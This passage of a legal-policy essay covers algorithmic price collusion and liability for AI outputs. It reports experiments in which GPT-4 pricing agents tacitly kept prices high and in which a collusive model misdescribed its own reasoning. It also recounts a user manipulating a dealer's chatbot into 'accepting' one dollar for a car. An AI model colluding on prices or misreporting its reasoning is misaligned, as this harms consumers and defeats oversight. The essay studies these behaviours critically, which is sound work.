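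New York can answer that price-fixing has always involved words, and that the Constitution has never protected a phone call in which two petrol station owners fix their prices. But a prosecutor in that case would have to prove that the owners agreed, while New York's law assumes agreement from a landlord's use of the software. If a court thinks that assumption is unfair to a landlord who only wanted a forecast, the state will have to defend the law as a rule about the software itself. It has a reasonable case where the software uses data from rivals' private leases, but a harder one where it uses public rents.

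Both statutes also depend on at least two competitors using the same system. They would be much harder to apply if landlords each ran their own program and rents rose anyway, without any human agreement.

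## What if pricing programs learn to keep prices high on their own?

The claim that automation puts conduct outside the law is hardest to answer when competitors each run their own pricing program and prices rise because every program has learned that cutting them is unprofitable. In that case, there may be no "agreement" among the competitors.

Sellers can keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to, because each expects the others to respond to a price cut. Economists call this tacit collusion. It is lawful among people, partly because people were thought to be bad at it.

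### Why a seller might leave its price alone

Imagine two sellers whose products each cost $1 to make and who share 100 possible customers. Some customers prefer one product and some the other, so the cheaper seller doesn't win everybody. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) ÷ (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

units a day, where the final 1 stands for customers who buy from neither. Several of the main experiments on pricing programs use this formula. It gives the following results, after rounding:

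| Situation | Price | Daily sales | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sellers compete | $1.47 each | 47 each | $22.29 each |
| Both charge the joint-profit price | $1.92 each | 36 each | $33.75 each |
| One undercuts the other | $1.66 | 62 | $41.17 |
| The seller it undercuts | $1.92 | 22 | $20.08 |

At $1.47 neither seller can gain by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price. A single company that owned both products would charge $1.92. If two separate sellers both charge $1.92, either can make an extra $7.42 in a day by cutting to $1.66. If its rival responds by charging $1.47 the next day, and the seller that made the cut does the same, that seller earns $22.29 that day instead of $33.75, a loss of $11.46. Economists call the rival's response a punishment. One day of it costs more than the cut gained, so a seller who expects it will stay at $1.92.

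If rivals don't notice for two days, undercutting gains the seller $14.84, and a single day of punishment no longer cancels that gain. Software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes therefore makes high prices easier to sustain, even if the software can't learn.

### Programs that found the strategy by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would discover such a strategy in this market. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of scores for its possible actions. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round. That made 225 possible situations and 3,375 scores. After each round the program updated one score:

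new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit just earned + δ × best score in the new situation)

The learning rate, α, sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ, which was 0.95, sets how much future profit counts. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to the ones with the highest scores. They started with no knowledge of the market, were not told to cooperate and could communicate only through their prices.

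The researchers measured the result as a profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (joint-profit maximum − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means competition, and 100% means perfect collusion. The average gain ranged from 70% to 90% across 10,000 combinations of settings, with 1,000 sessions for each.

High prices alone would not prove collusion, since a program might not have learned that cutting its price would raise its profit. To test for this, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled, then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. Where both had settled at $1.78, the other program cut its price to about $1.54 in the next round. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the first program's long-run profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

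A second test is at least as persuasive. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, so that future punishment mattered much less, the profit gain fell to 16%, and the coarse list of 15 prices could by itself produce a gain of up to about 12%. The programs priced almost competitively when collusion made little sense, which suggests that the high prices elsewhere came from a learned strategy rather than poor learning.

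### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, could not see which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article with the same title. The team tracked how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met that test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

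Stations that buy pricing software may differ from those that don't, so researchers used adoption across a station's brand to estimate the software's effect. Margins rose by roughly 15%, but only at stations with local competition. In areas with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software. Better demand forecasting should also help a station with no rivals, which suggests that forecasting alone doesn't explain the increase.

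The size of the increase where all stations adopted is less certain than the pattern, though even the lowest estimate is large. Clark and Ershov put it at almost 40%, compared with areas where no station adopted. The Marketing Science Institute's webinar summary, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gives 30%, and a review, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), cites 28% for areas with two stations.

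Stations in fully adopting areas also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. That looks like punishment for undercutting, though ordinary price-matching would look much the same. The bigger problem is that nobody outside the industry knows which program each station used. Harrington (2024), an economist who studies cartels, says software from one company, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany. If neighbouring stations shared a vendor, the case might be more like RealPage's than like separate programs learning by themselves. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

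### Language models with an instruction to make money

Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can follow written instructions, don't need to learn each market from scratch. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports experiments, begun in late 2023, in which two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for the two sellers for 300 rounds. Each copy received up to 100 rounds of price history, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. Neither was told that its competitor was a program.

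Every copy's main instruction was to maximise the user's profit in the long run, but the researchers varied the lines that followed. One version told the model to explore different strategies but not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged riskier experiments and added that pricing below the competitor "will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each version 21 times. Both produced prices above $1.47, but the first led to much higher prices, with profits close to the joint maximum. The second led to an average price of $1.69 and a profit gain of about 55% on Calvano's measure.

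A shop manager could write either version without thinking about collusion. The extra fact in the second version doesn't seem to explain the difference, because models given the first version also answered, all 20 times, that a lower price would sell more.

Fish and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' notes. Models with the first instruction wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the sessions, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran the next round again. Prices rose by about 4 cents, or 5% of the markup at the joint-profit price. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. These effects are small, so the notes about price wars are probably only part of the explanation.

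Rewording the instruction does not reliably fix the problem. The researchers added a statement to the second version that earlier profit is better than later profit, which in theory should make collusion harder. The average price fell only from $1.689 to $1.685, and the models' plans became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars.

Instructions can also be refined to promote collusion. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that starts with no extra guidance and refines an instruction shared by two selling agents over repeated rounds. A company that did this with a competitor would fall under ordinary price-fixing law, but that law would be much harder to apply if the company refined only its own instruction against a simulated rival.

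### Would this happen in a real market?

The most damaging objection used to be that the programs learned too slowly. At a typical setting, Calvano's programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, or 97 years at one price change an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a newer method that learns from each result about nearby prices as well as the one it tried. Some pairs of programs reached stable high prices within about 50,000 rounds, or roughly six years of hourly changes. In 36% of the tests, punishment by the other program made a one-round price cut unprofitable. In most of the others, a cut was profitable, but the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent.

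Six years is still a long time for programs to learn to keep prices high, but companies can train them before using them. Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with unfamiliar rivals and found that the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered substantially in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Language models reached high prices within 300 rounds, which is under two weeks at one price an hour, so the objection that learning takes too long now has little force against them.

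A better objection is that the simulated markets were simple. Calvano's team tried to answer it by adding sellers, unequal costs and random changes in demand. The gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, which is lower than with two but far from competitive. The result was weakest when a seller randomly entered and left the market. The gain then fell below 60%, and price cuts were often profitable. Fish and colleagues also found high prices when demand varied or when customers valued one product more.

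However, when their test gave one model the first version of the instructions and its rival the second, the more aggressive model earned more, though both still charged more than the competitive price. A company would therefore have a reason to switch to the aggressive version, and its rival might have to follow. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also objects that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets, and notes that there is little public data because companies have only recently started using language models for pricing.

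Companies also have to choose to use these programs and let them run without stepping in. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants chose whether to adopt a pricing algorithm and, in one version, could override it. The experiment found only limited evidence that algorithms encouraged collusion. But according to Clark and Ershov, software developers say a large majority of their customers let the programs run without human intervention, so the participants may have been more cautious than real buyers.

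Results depend heavily on the model and its settings. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the first instruction with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The average price was $1.79 and the profit gain about 43%, well below GPT-4's near-maximum but still far above the competitive level. Lee and Park's *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) tested nine models in markets with two and three sellers, and found that even the model whose stated reasoning best matched how it set prices kept prices above the competitive level. So tacit collusion is not inevitable, but a company cannot safely assume that a newer model will avoid it. The risk seems greatest in markets with few sellers and visible prices.

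### Leave it lawful?

No competition authority appears to have brought a case based only on programs that learned on their own to keep prices high. The cases over posters, Lithuanian holidays and RealPage all involved contact between competitors or a common supplier. Clark and Ershov say that a company that independently decided to adopt such software would not break the competition statutes of most jurisdictions.

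American officials can try a broader law, the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition" and does not mention agreements. The Commission used it against makers of petrol additives that had independently adopted practices, such as announcing price rises in advance, that made it easier to keep prices aligned. In 1984 the Second Circuit set aside the Commission's order because the Commission had shown neither collusion nor oppressive conduct. A case about learning programs would probably face the same objection.

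The strongest reason to leave tacit collusion lawful is that it is hard to decide what to order a seller to do instead. A court can forbid sellers to discuss prices with each other, but it can hardly tell a shop to ignore how its rival will react. The other traditional reason, that such collusion is rare, is getting weaker. Calvano and colleagues cite a review of early laboratory experiments in which pairs of human sellers often colluded, groups of three rarely did, and larger groups almost never did. Later experiments with people gave more mixed results, but it would still be a change if groups of four pricing programs routinely colluded.

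Existing law may reach some of these cases because of what managers know. If a manager buys a program because rivals have it and expects it to keep prices steady, a claimant could point to *Interstate Circuit*, where knowing participation in a common plan was enough to establish an unlawful conspiracy. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official responsible for criminal antitrust enforcement, said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", as Fish and colleagues quote him. That answers the claim that no one acted, since a company remains responsible for prices it lets a model set, but it doesn't establish the missing agreement between rivals.

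### Ban the program, or test it?

Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law target the pricing rule instead. A company would commit the offence by using a program that rewards rivals for high prices and punishes them for cuts, whether or not anyone had agreed to it. Courts look for communication between people because a person's pricing rule exists only in their head, but investigators can examine a program's rule. They would also not need to find a human intention, which hacking law, for example, still requires.

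It would be hard to say which rules to ban, because matching a rival's price cut is often just competition. The two-seller example suggests a better test, which is to see what a program does while its rival keeps charging $1.92. A program that competes should cut its price to about $1.66. One that stays at $1.92, and drops sharply only after the rival cuts, is giving up easy profit in a way that looks like collusion. Even then, it might never have tried a lower price, so investigators would need to check whether it had learned that its rival would punish a cut.

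Calvano and colleagues suggest that agencies and courts demand a suspect program and test it in a simulation of its market. Clark and Ershov add that regulators could test programs before companies use them. Investigators can reset a program, change one input and run it again, which they can't do with a sales manager. But Calvano and colleagues found that most of the coordination disappeared at first when a program faced an unfamiliar rival, so testing in advance could miss it. An investigator would get better evidence by testing the deployed program, with everything it had learned, against a simulation of its actual rivals.

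Asking a language model whether it would collude, or reading its written reasoning, is a poor substitute for testing its behavior. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user into collusion, it answered no. Lee and Park found that the most collusive model they tested accurately reported its aim of cooperating but misdescribed how it reached its prices. They concluded that monitoring a model's written reasoning is not enough by itself.

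This uncertainty also affects what punishment would be fair. It would be unfair to imprison a shopkeeper who gave a model an innocent instruction and relied on its assurance. A ban would be easier to defend if it began with an order to change the program and reserved penalties for companies that knew what the program was doing or refused to test it.

A ban that covered only competitors might be too narrow. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learn strategies that exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. The platform and sellers need not be rivals, and neither has to punish the other for a price cut.

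### Change the market instead

Regulators could avoid the question of blame by changing how a whole market works. They might block mergers more readily where programs set prices, since Calvano's programs colluded less as the number of sellers rose. They could also limit how often sellers change prices or what sellers know about one another, but two experiments with petrol prices show how this can go wrong.

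Since 1 April 2026, German petrol stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon. The rule covers every station and was not aimed at algorithms. *12 O'Clock Fuel Rule* (2026), from the Düsseldorf economics institute DICE, compares about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the change and reports that petrol margins rose by about six cents a litre. The rule may not have caused all of that rise, because the period was short and the Iran war was disturbing oil prices. Still, a fixed time for increases lets every seller know when its rivals' increases will come, which is useful to anyone trying to keep prices up.

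In a second case, petrol companies in Melbourne, Australia, coordinated prices without speaking to each other by using a shared platform for price data, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*. Members of an earlier Australian cartel had needed 40 to 45 phone calls to coordinate a price rise. An antitrust settlement then cut one firm off from the platform's detailed data while others kept it. In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025) found that competition weakened afterwards. They argue that a firm that cannot see its rivals' latest prices cannot react to them quickly, so its own price becomes a commitment that the others can rely on. A regulator that restricts pricing data would therefore probably do better to restrict it for every seller at once.

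## Can a company disown what its software agreed to, said or decided?

When two sellers' programs each learn to keep prices high, there may be no agreement for antitrust law to punish. But when a company's software accepts a trade, answers a customer or turns down a job applicant, the contract, statement or decision plainly exists. The company usually tries to disown it with a version of the no-actor claim, arguing that the program did it and nobody at the company did.

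### A trade at 250 times the market price

Quoine, the Singapore exchange that reversed a customer's trades, did about 98% of the market-making on its own platform, constantly offering to buy and sell so that others could trade. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that made these offers. Over the next six days the offers ran down. Two customers, Yu Tomita and the trading firm Pulsar, had borrowed ether to trade with. Quoine's software calculated from the few remaining offers that the two might not be able to repay, so it bought ether for them at the best price available.

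By then the best price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software normally based its prices on the 20 best offers on the exchange. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when there were too few offers to use. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, when the ether was worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on the exchange's terms, under which filling an order was "irreversible".

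In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges held that Quoine had broken its contract. They also readily found that the trades themselves were contracts. A car park owner who installs a ticket machine makes an offer to any driver who puts money in it, and the judges reasoned similarly about traders who leave software running. It did not matter that nobody knew in advance that the trades would happen, or at what price.

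Quoine's better argument relied on the law of mistake. If a seller accidentally quotes a price per pound instead of per piece, a buyer who notices the mistake cannot hold the seller to it. In Singapore the contract is void if the buyer actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set it aside if the buyer did not know but should have, and behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what somebody knew when the parties made the contract, and here two computers had made it overnight. If the judges had considered only that moment, any company could have avoided these rules by trading through software.

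They therefore considered whether, at any time from when he wrote the program until the trades took place, Boonen knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he meant to profit from that. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 from unexpected events, that he had lowered it from 50 bitcoin to 10, and that he had not thought in any detail about who might pay it. The majority accepted these findings and added that Pulsar and Tomita had been mistaken only about whether Quoine's exchange would work properly, not about a term of the contract.

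Judge Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords." He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of these trades. Boonen's email to Quoine at 6.15 the next morning, about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", showed what Boonen himself had thought. Mance would have let Quoine reverse the trades, since B2C2 would lose only a windfall and nobody had suggested that it would harm anyone else. The majority answered that people who choose to trade this way give up the chance to look at the terms before they are bound, and that judges should not give it back afterwards.

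Mance's result seems fairer on these facts. The majority's test somewhat favours programmers who give little thought to when an extreme price might be accepted, although deliberate blindness still counts as knowledge, as it did for Aimster. The majority's rule gives traders the certainty they value. It binds lower courts in Singapore but is only persuasive elsewhere.

The decision also comes closer than any of the American cases to accepting a permission claim. The majority thought the traders were "content to abide by what the relevant algorithms did", at least within their programmed limits. But B2C2 won under contract law and Quoine's own terms, and code had no special status in the reasoning. Quoine had published a right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but in a separate risk statement that the judges held was not part of the agreement.

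The majority's test would be hard to apply to a language model. Boonen's program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the judges could trace the price back to a number he had chosen. Nobody at a company chooses the sentences a language model produces. The trial judge had said that the law would have to develop for a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own. Mance's test would be easier to apply, because it does not depend on what a programmer foresaw.

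### Contracts that nobody read

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that covers contracts made by software. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts or answers transactions without a person reviewing them. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what they did or saw the terms, so a company cannot escape a deal merely by showing that no employee approved it.

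The Act gives some relief for mistakes, but only to individuals. Someone who mistypes an order can undo it if the seller's program gave them no chance to correct the error, provided they act promptly and have not benefited from the order. A company has no similar right when its own program makes the mistake. The Act's official commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day learn from experience, and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if that happened.

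The UN's commission on international trade law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Under it, the parties can agree on who an automated system's actions are attributed to. If they have not agreed, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take it. But the other side cannot rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, this. This is closer to Mance's view than to the majority's, though Quoine might still have lost if knowledge gained the next morning comes too late. The model law has no force in a country until its legislature enacts it.

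An incident in December 2023 shows why the exception is useful. A visitor to a California car dealer's website told its chatbot, which ran on ChatGPT, to agree with anything the customer said and to call every reply a legally binding offer. He then got it to accept one dollar for a large new Chevrolet. The dealer did not hand over the car, and the case never reached a court. Under the American Act, the dealer could not have won just by arguing that no salesperson was involved. But the visitor knew the dealer did not mean to sell at that price, so he would almost certainly have lost under both ordinary contract law and the UN's exception.

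### The airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt, by contrast, believed what a chatbot said. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that a passenger could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that hears claims of up to C$5,000.

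The case became famous for the argument that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those words were the tribunal member's summary of what Air Canada's position amounted to, though *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) attributes the argument to the airline. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this a remarkable submission. The defence would have been weak even for a human employee, because companies are often liable for what their staff tell customers.

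In February 2024 the tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and customers had no reason to know that one part of its website was more reliable than another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The decision binds no other court. It also does not make companies liable for every chatbot error, because negligence depends on how careful the company was. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and corrected errors quickly would have a better defence.

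### Google's answers in Munich

A German court went further in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. In January 2026 someone searched for the name of a Munich publishing business with the German word for "scam", which Google's search box had suggested. The summary began with "Yes". It described subscription traps and frequent name changes, and linked the business to a company that sends unexpected invoices. One of the pages it cited was a law firm's warning about other companies, which did not mention the publisher.

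The publisher and a related company sought an injunction, and on 28 May LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts, granted most of it. Google mainly argued that it only displayed other people's information automatically. Under a 2018 decision of Germany's highest civil court, a search engine has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation, because nobody could check the whole web and the internet would be close to unusable without search.

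The Munich judges held that a summary is different. They found that Google's AI had drawn its own conclusions and presented them in its own words, under its own headings, with advice on what to do next. Only Google could influence how the AI worked. Some of the worst claims appeared on none of the linked pages. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports Google's reply that the summaries "reflect" what is already on the web, but the court had found that this was not true of these claims. The judges also noted that people can use the web without AI summaries, and that Google could compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone.

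Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the summaries to newspaper headlines, for which a publisher can be liable even if the article corrects the impression they give. It added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

The judgment's most persuasive point is that the publisher had no one else to sue, because the linked websites had not made the false claims. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, nobody would be answerable for a false claim that took some investigation to disprove. The buyers who sued Uniswap had an injury but no defendant they could identify, and the Munich judges were unwilling to leave the publisher in the same position by treating Google as a mere intermediary.

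Google had also changed the summary by then and argued that the matter was closed. The court disagreed, because Google had not given a binding promise and could not rule out that its algorithms would generate the text again.

The court treated some of the statements as opinions, which the German constitution protects strongly, but gave Google's interest in them little weight. It reasoned that an algorithm had produced them, so they were mainly a business activity and not the expression of anyone's convictions. This reasoning explains why Google could not rely much on freedom of expression once the court had found it responsible. Schneier and Sanders quote the passage as if it explained why Google was responsible.

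The ruling is only a preliminary injunction from a court of first instance. This kind of order does not require fault, so the court did not decide whether Google would owe damages. The judges also left open whether Google must check a summary before anyone complains, because the publisher's lawyers had complained twice. They refused to ban a claim that the publisher worked with a particular debt collector because the publisher had not shown that the claim was false. Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) that it intended to appeal, and no appeal ruling appears to have come by early December.

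An American case shows that a warning to users can sometimes protect a company. In 2023 ChatGPT gave a journalist a false account in which Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. The journalist quickly found that it was untrue and did not publish it. A Georgia state judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because its disclaimers meant that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. Walters had also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had lost anything. Readers are less likely to dismiss a summary that opens with "Yes" at the top of a search page, and the publisher in Munich did not have to prove fault. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, whom a Google summary falsely described as a sex offender, has sued in Ontario. His case could show how a court treats a summary that readers may well have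 believed.

### Rejected at 1:50 in the morning

Companies also use software to make decisions about people. Employers use Workday's software to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none of them, according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024). One rejection reached him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In February 2023, he sued Workday instead of the employers.

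Workday argued that it only supplied software and that its customers did the hiring. It also argued that the federal discrimination statutes didn't cover it, because they apply to employers and employment agencies and it was neither. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be an agent if its customers had handed it the job of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interviews. As the law firm Seyfarth quotes her, Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software was "not simply implementing in a rote way" the employers' criteria. She contrasted it with spreadsheets and email, to which employers delegate no such responsibility.

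Lin rejected Mobley's theory that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not alleged that it found workers for employers. But she worried that if Workday could not be treated as the employers' agent, companies could "escape liability" by handing their hiring decisions to someone else, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*. The legal agent is Workday, a company that uses the software to do its work, so her reasoning does not require treating the software as a person. Employers can still be liable for their own part in the hiring.

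Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those based on disparate impact. A practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but disproportionately shuts out a protected group without a good enough business reason. The no-actor claim is of little use against a law like this, because the claimant does not have to prove that anyone intended the result.

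In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard she applied as a "low bar", and Workday can ask her to reverse the decision once there is more evidence. People aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*.

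In 2026 Workday also argued that the age discrimination statute protects employees and not applicants, pointing to Congress's failed attempts to amend it. Lin rejected this argument on 6 March, though HR Dive reports that she dismissed some California claims and one claimant's disability claim and gave the claimants three weeks to fix the problems. Heather Bussing, an employment lawyer, wrote in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the order did not have much effect.

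Workday then argued that California's law did not cover people outside the state who had applied for jobs elsewhere. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that Lin called this argument "odd" for a California company because it would apparently expose Workday to the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world. She let the out-of-state applicants' claims proceed in June.

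More than three years into the case, nobody has proved that Workday's software discriminates. Lin assumed that Mobley's allegations were true when she ruled on the agent theory, and other judges need not follow her rulings. No decision on the merits appears to have followed by early December 2026.

### Were any of these systems agents?

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as any system that uses AI to choose and take actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. B2C2's software acted without approval, but it followed fixed rules and did not choose its actions in any meaningful sense. Google's summaries used AI but only displayed text. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, but Moffatt used it shortly before ChatGPT's release, so it was probably much simpler than the chatbots companies use now.

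Workday's software comes closest to an AI agent. If it did reject people in the middle of the night with no recruiter involved, it took an action that mattered to them, but it still performed only one step of a process the employers had set up. Unlike Perplexity's shopping agent in the case Amazon brought, it did not plan a task or use other companies' websites. If the evidence shows that recruiters reviewed its recommendations, Workday will have a better argument that it supplied only a tool.

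Blycha and colleagues argue that there is a "legal attribution gap" when AI agents cause harm. These cases suggest that the gap is small when a company uses software to serve its own customers, because judges can treat the output as the company's even if no one there foresaw it. A California statute, AB 316, also limits the no-actor claim by barring defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

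Schneier and Sanders go further and want the law to treat AI agents as legal agents of whoever deploys them, as it treats employees. Companies would then be responsible for most of what their software does, but the limits of agency law would also apply. A business is not always bound when an employee exceeds their authority, particularly if the other side knew it. The car dealer could use that rule against the man who asked for a one-dollar Chevrolet, but Air Canada could not have used it against Moffatt, who had no reason to doubt the chatbot's answer.

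## When an AI agent uses a website, who is using it?

Air Canada and Google had to answer for what their software told people, but Perplexity, an AI start-up, has so far avoided liability for what its software does on Amazon's website, because three judges decided that its customers were the ones using the site. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on how the CFAA, the hacking statute, applies to AI agents.

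### How Comet shops

Perplexity released Comet, a web browser, in 2025. Like Google Chrome, it runs on the user's own computer, but it also has an optional AI agent, which the judges called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, the browser fetches a page from Amazon's servers and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, where AI models work out the next step, such as which link to click. The servers send back that instruction, the Assistant carries it out in the browser, and the browser fetches the next page. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

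The user's Amazon password also stays on the user's computer, according to *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), which the civil liberties group filed with Mozilla and others. After the user logs in, the browser, like Chrome and Firefox, identifies them to Amazon with a cookie, a string of characters that Amazon issued.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products into its store. Amazon says the two companies had agreed in 2024 to pause this kind of AI shopping and that Perplexity broke the agreement, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal the agent, which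 made the agent hard for Amazon to block.

In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet did not let customers add a product to a delivery already on its way. It also said that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Country News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity suspected Amazon also had advertising in mind, because Perplexity's agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's ads. Advertising seems to be part of the dispute, since Amazon argued that it has to filter out AI traffic before it can charge advertisers, according to eMarketer's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Amazon had also launched its own AI agents in 2025.

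### The customer's permission and Amazon's

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California statute. Besides unauthorised access, a company suing under the CFAA must show that the defendant obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco first indicated that the case was close, but on 9 March 2026 she granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the whole case. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The cost of the hours Amazon's staff had spent trying to block Comet easily met the $5,000 requirement.

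Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. Power ran a site where people could see their contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotion, it had messages sent to its users' friends inside Facebook, with the users' consent. Facebook told Power in writing to stop, but Power continued. The judges held that the users' consent was no longer enough to authorize its access. They compared Power to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe-deposit box and then arrives at the bank with a shotgun. If the bank bans that person, the key does not entitle them to return.

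On this view, Amazon's customers could let Perplexity use their accounts, but Amazon's letter had banned Perplexity from the site. Chesney's order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and told it to destroy the data collected there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit suspended it during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

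### Who went in?

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote for all three judges that Amazon would probably fail to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all, so he did not need to decide whose permission counted.

Smith began with the words "whoever ... intentionally accesses". "Whoever" means a person, which in federal criminal law includes a company. The Assistant is neither, and Smith wrote that "however advanced" it is, it is a tool. That alone does little to help Perplexity, since a burglar who uses a crowbar has still entered the house. So Smith also asked whether Perplexity was using the Assistant to get into Amazon's computers.

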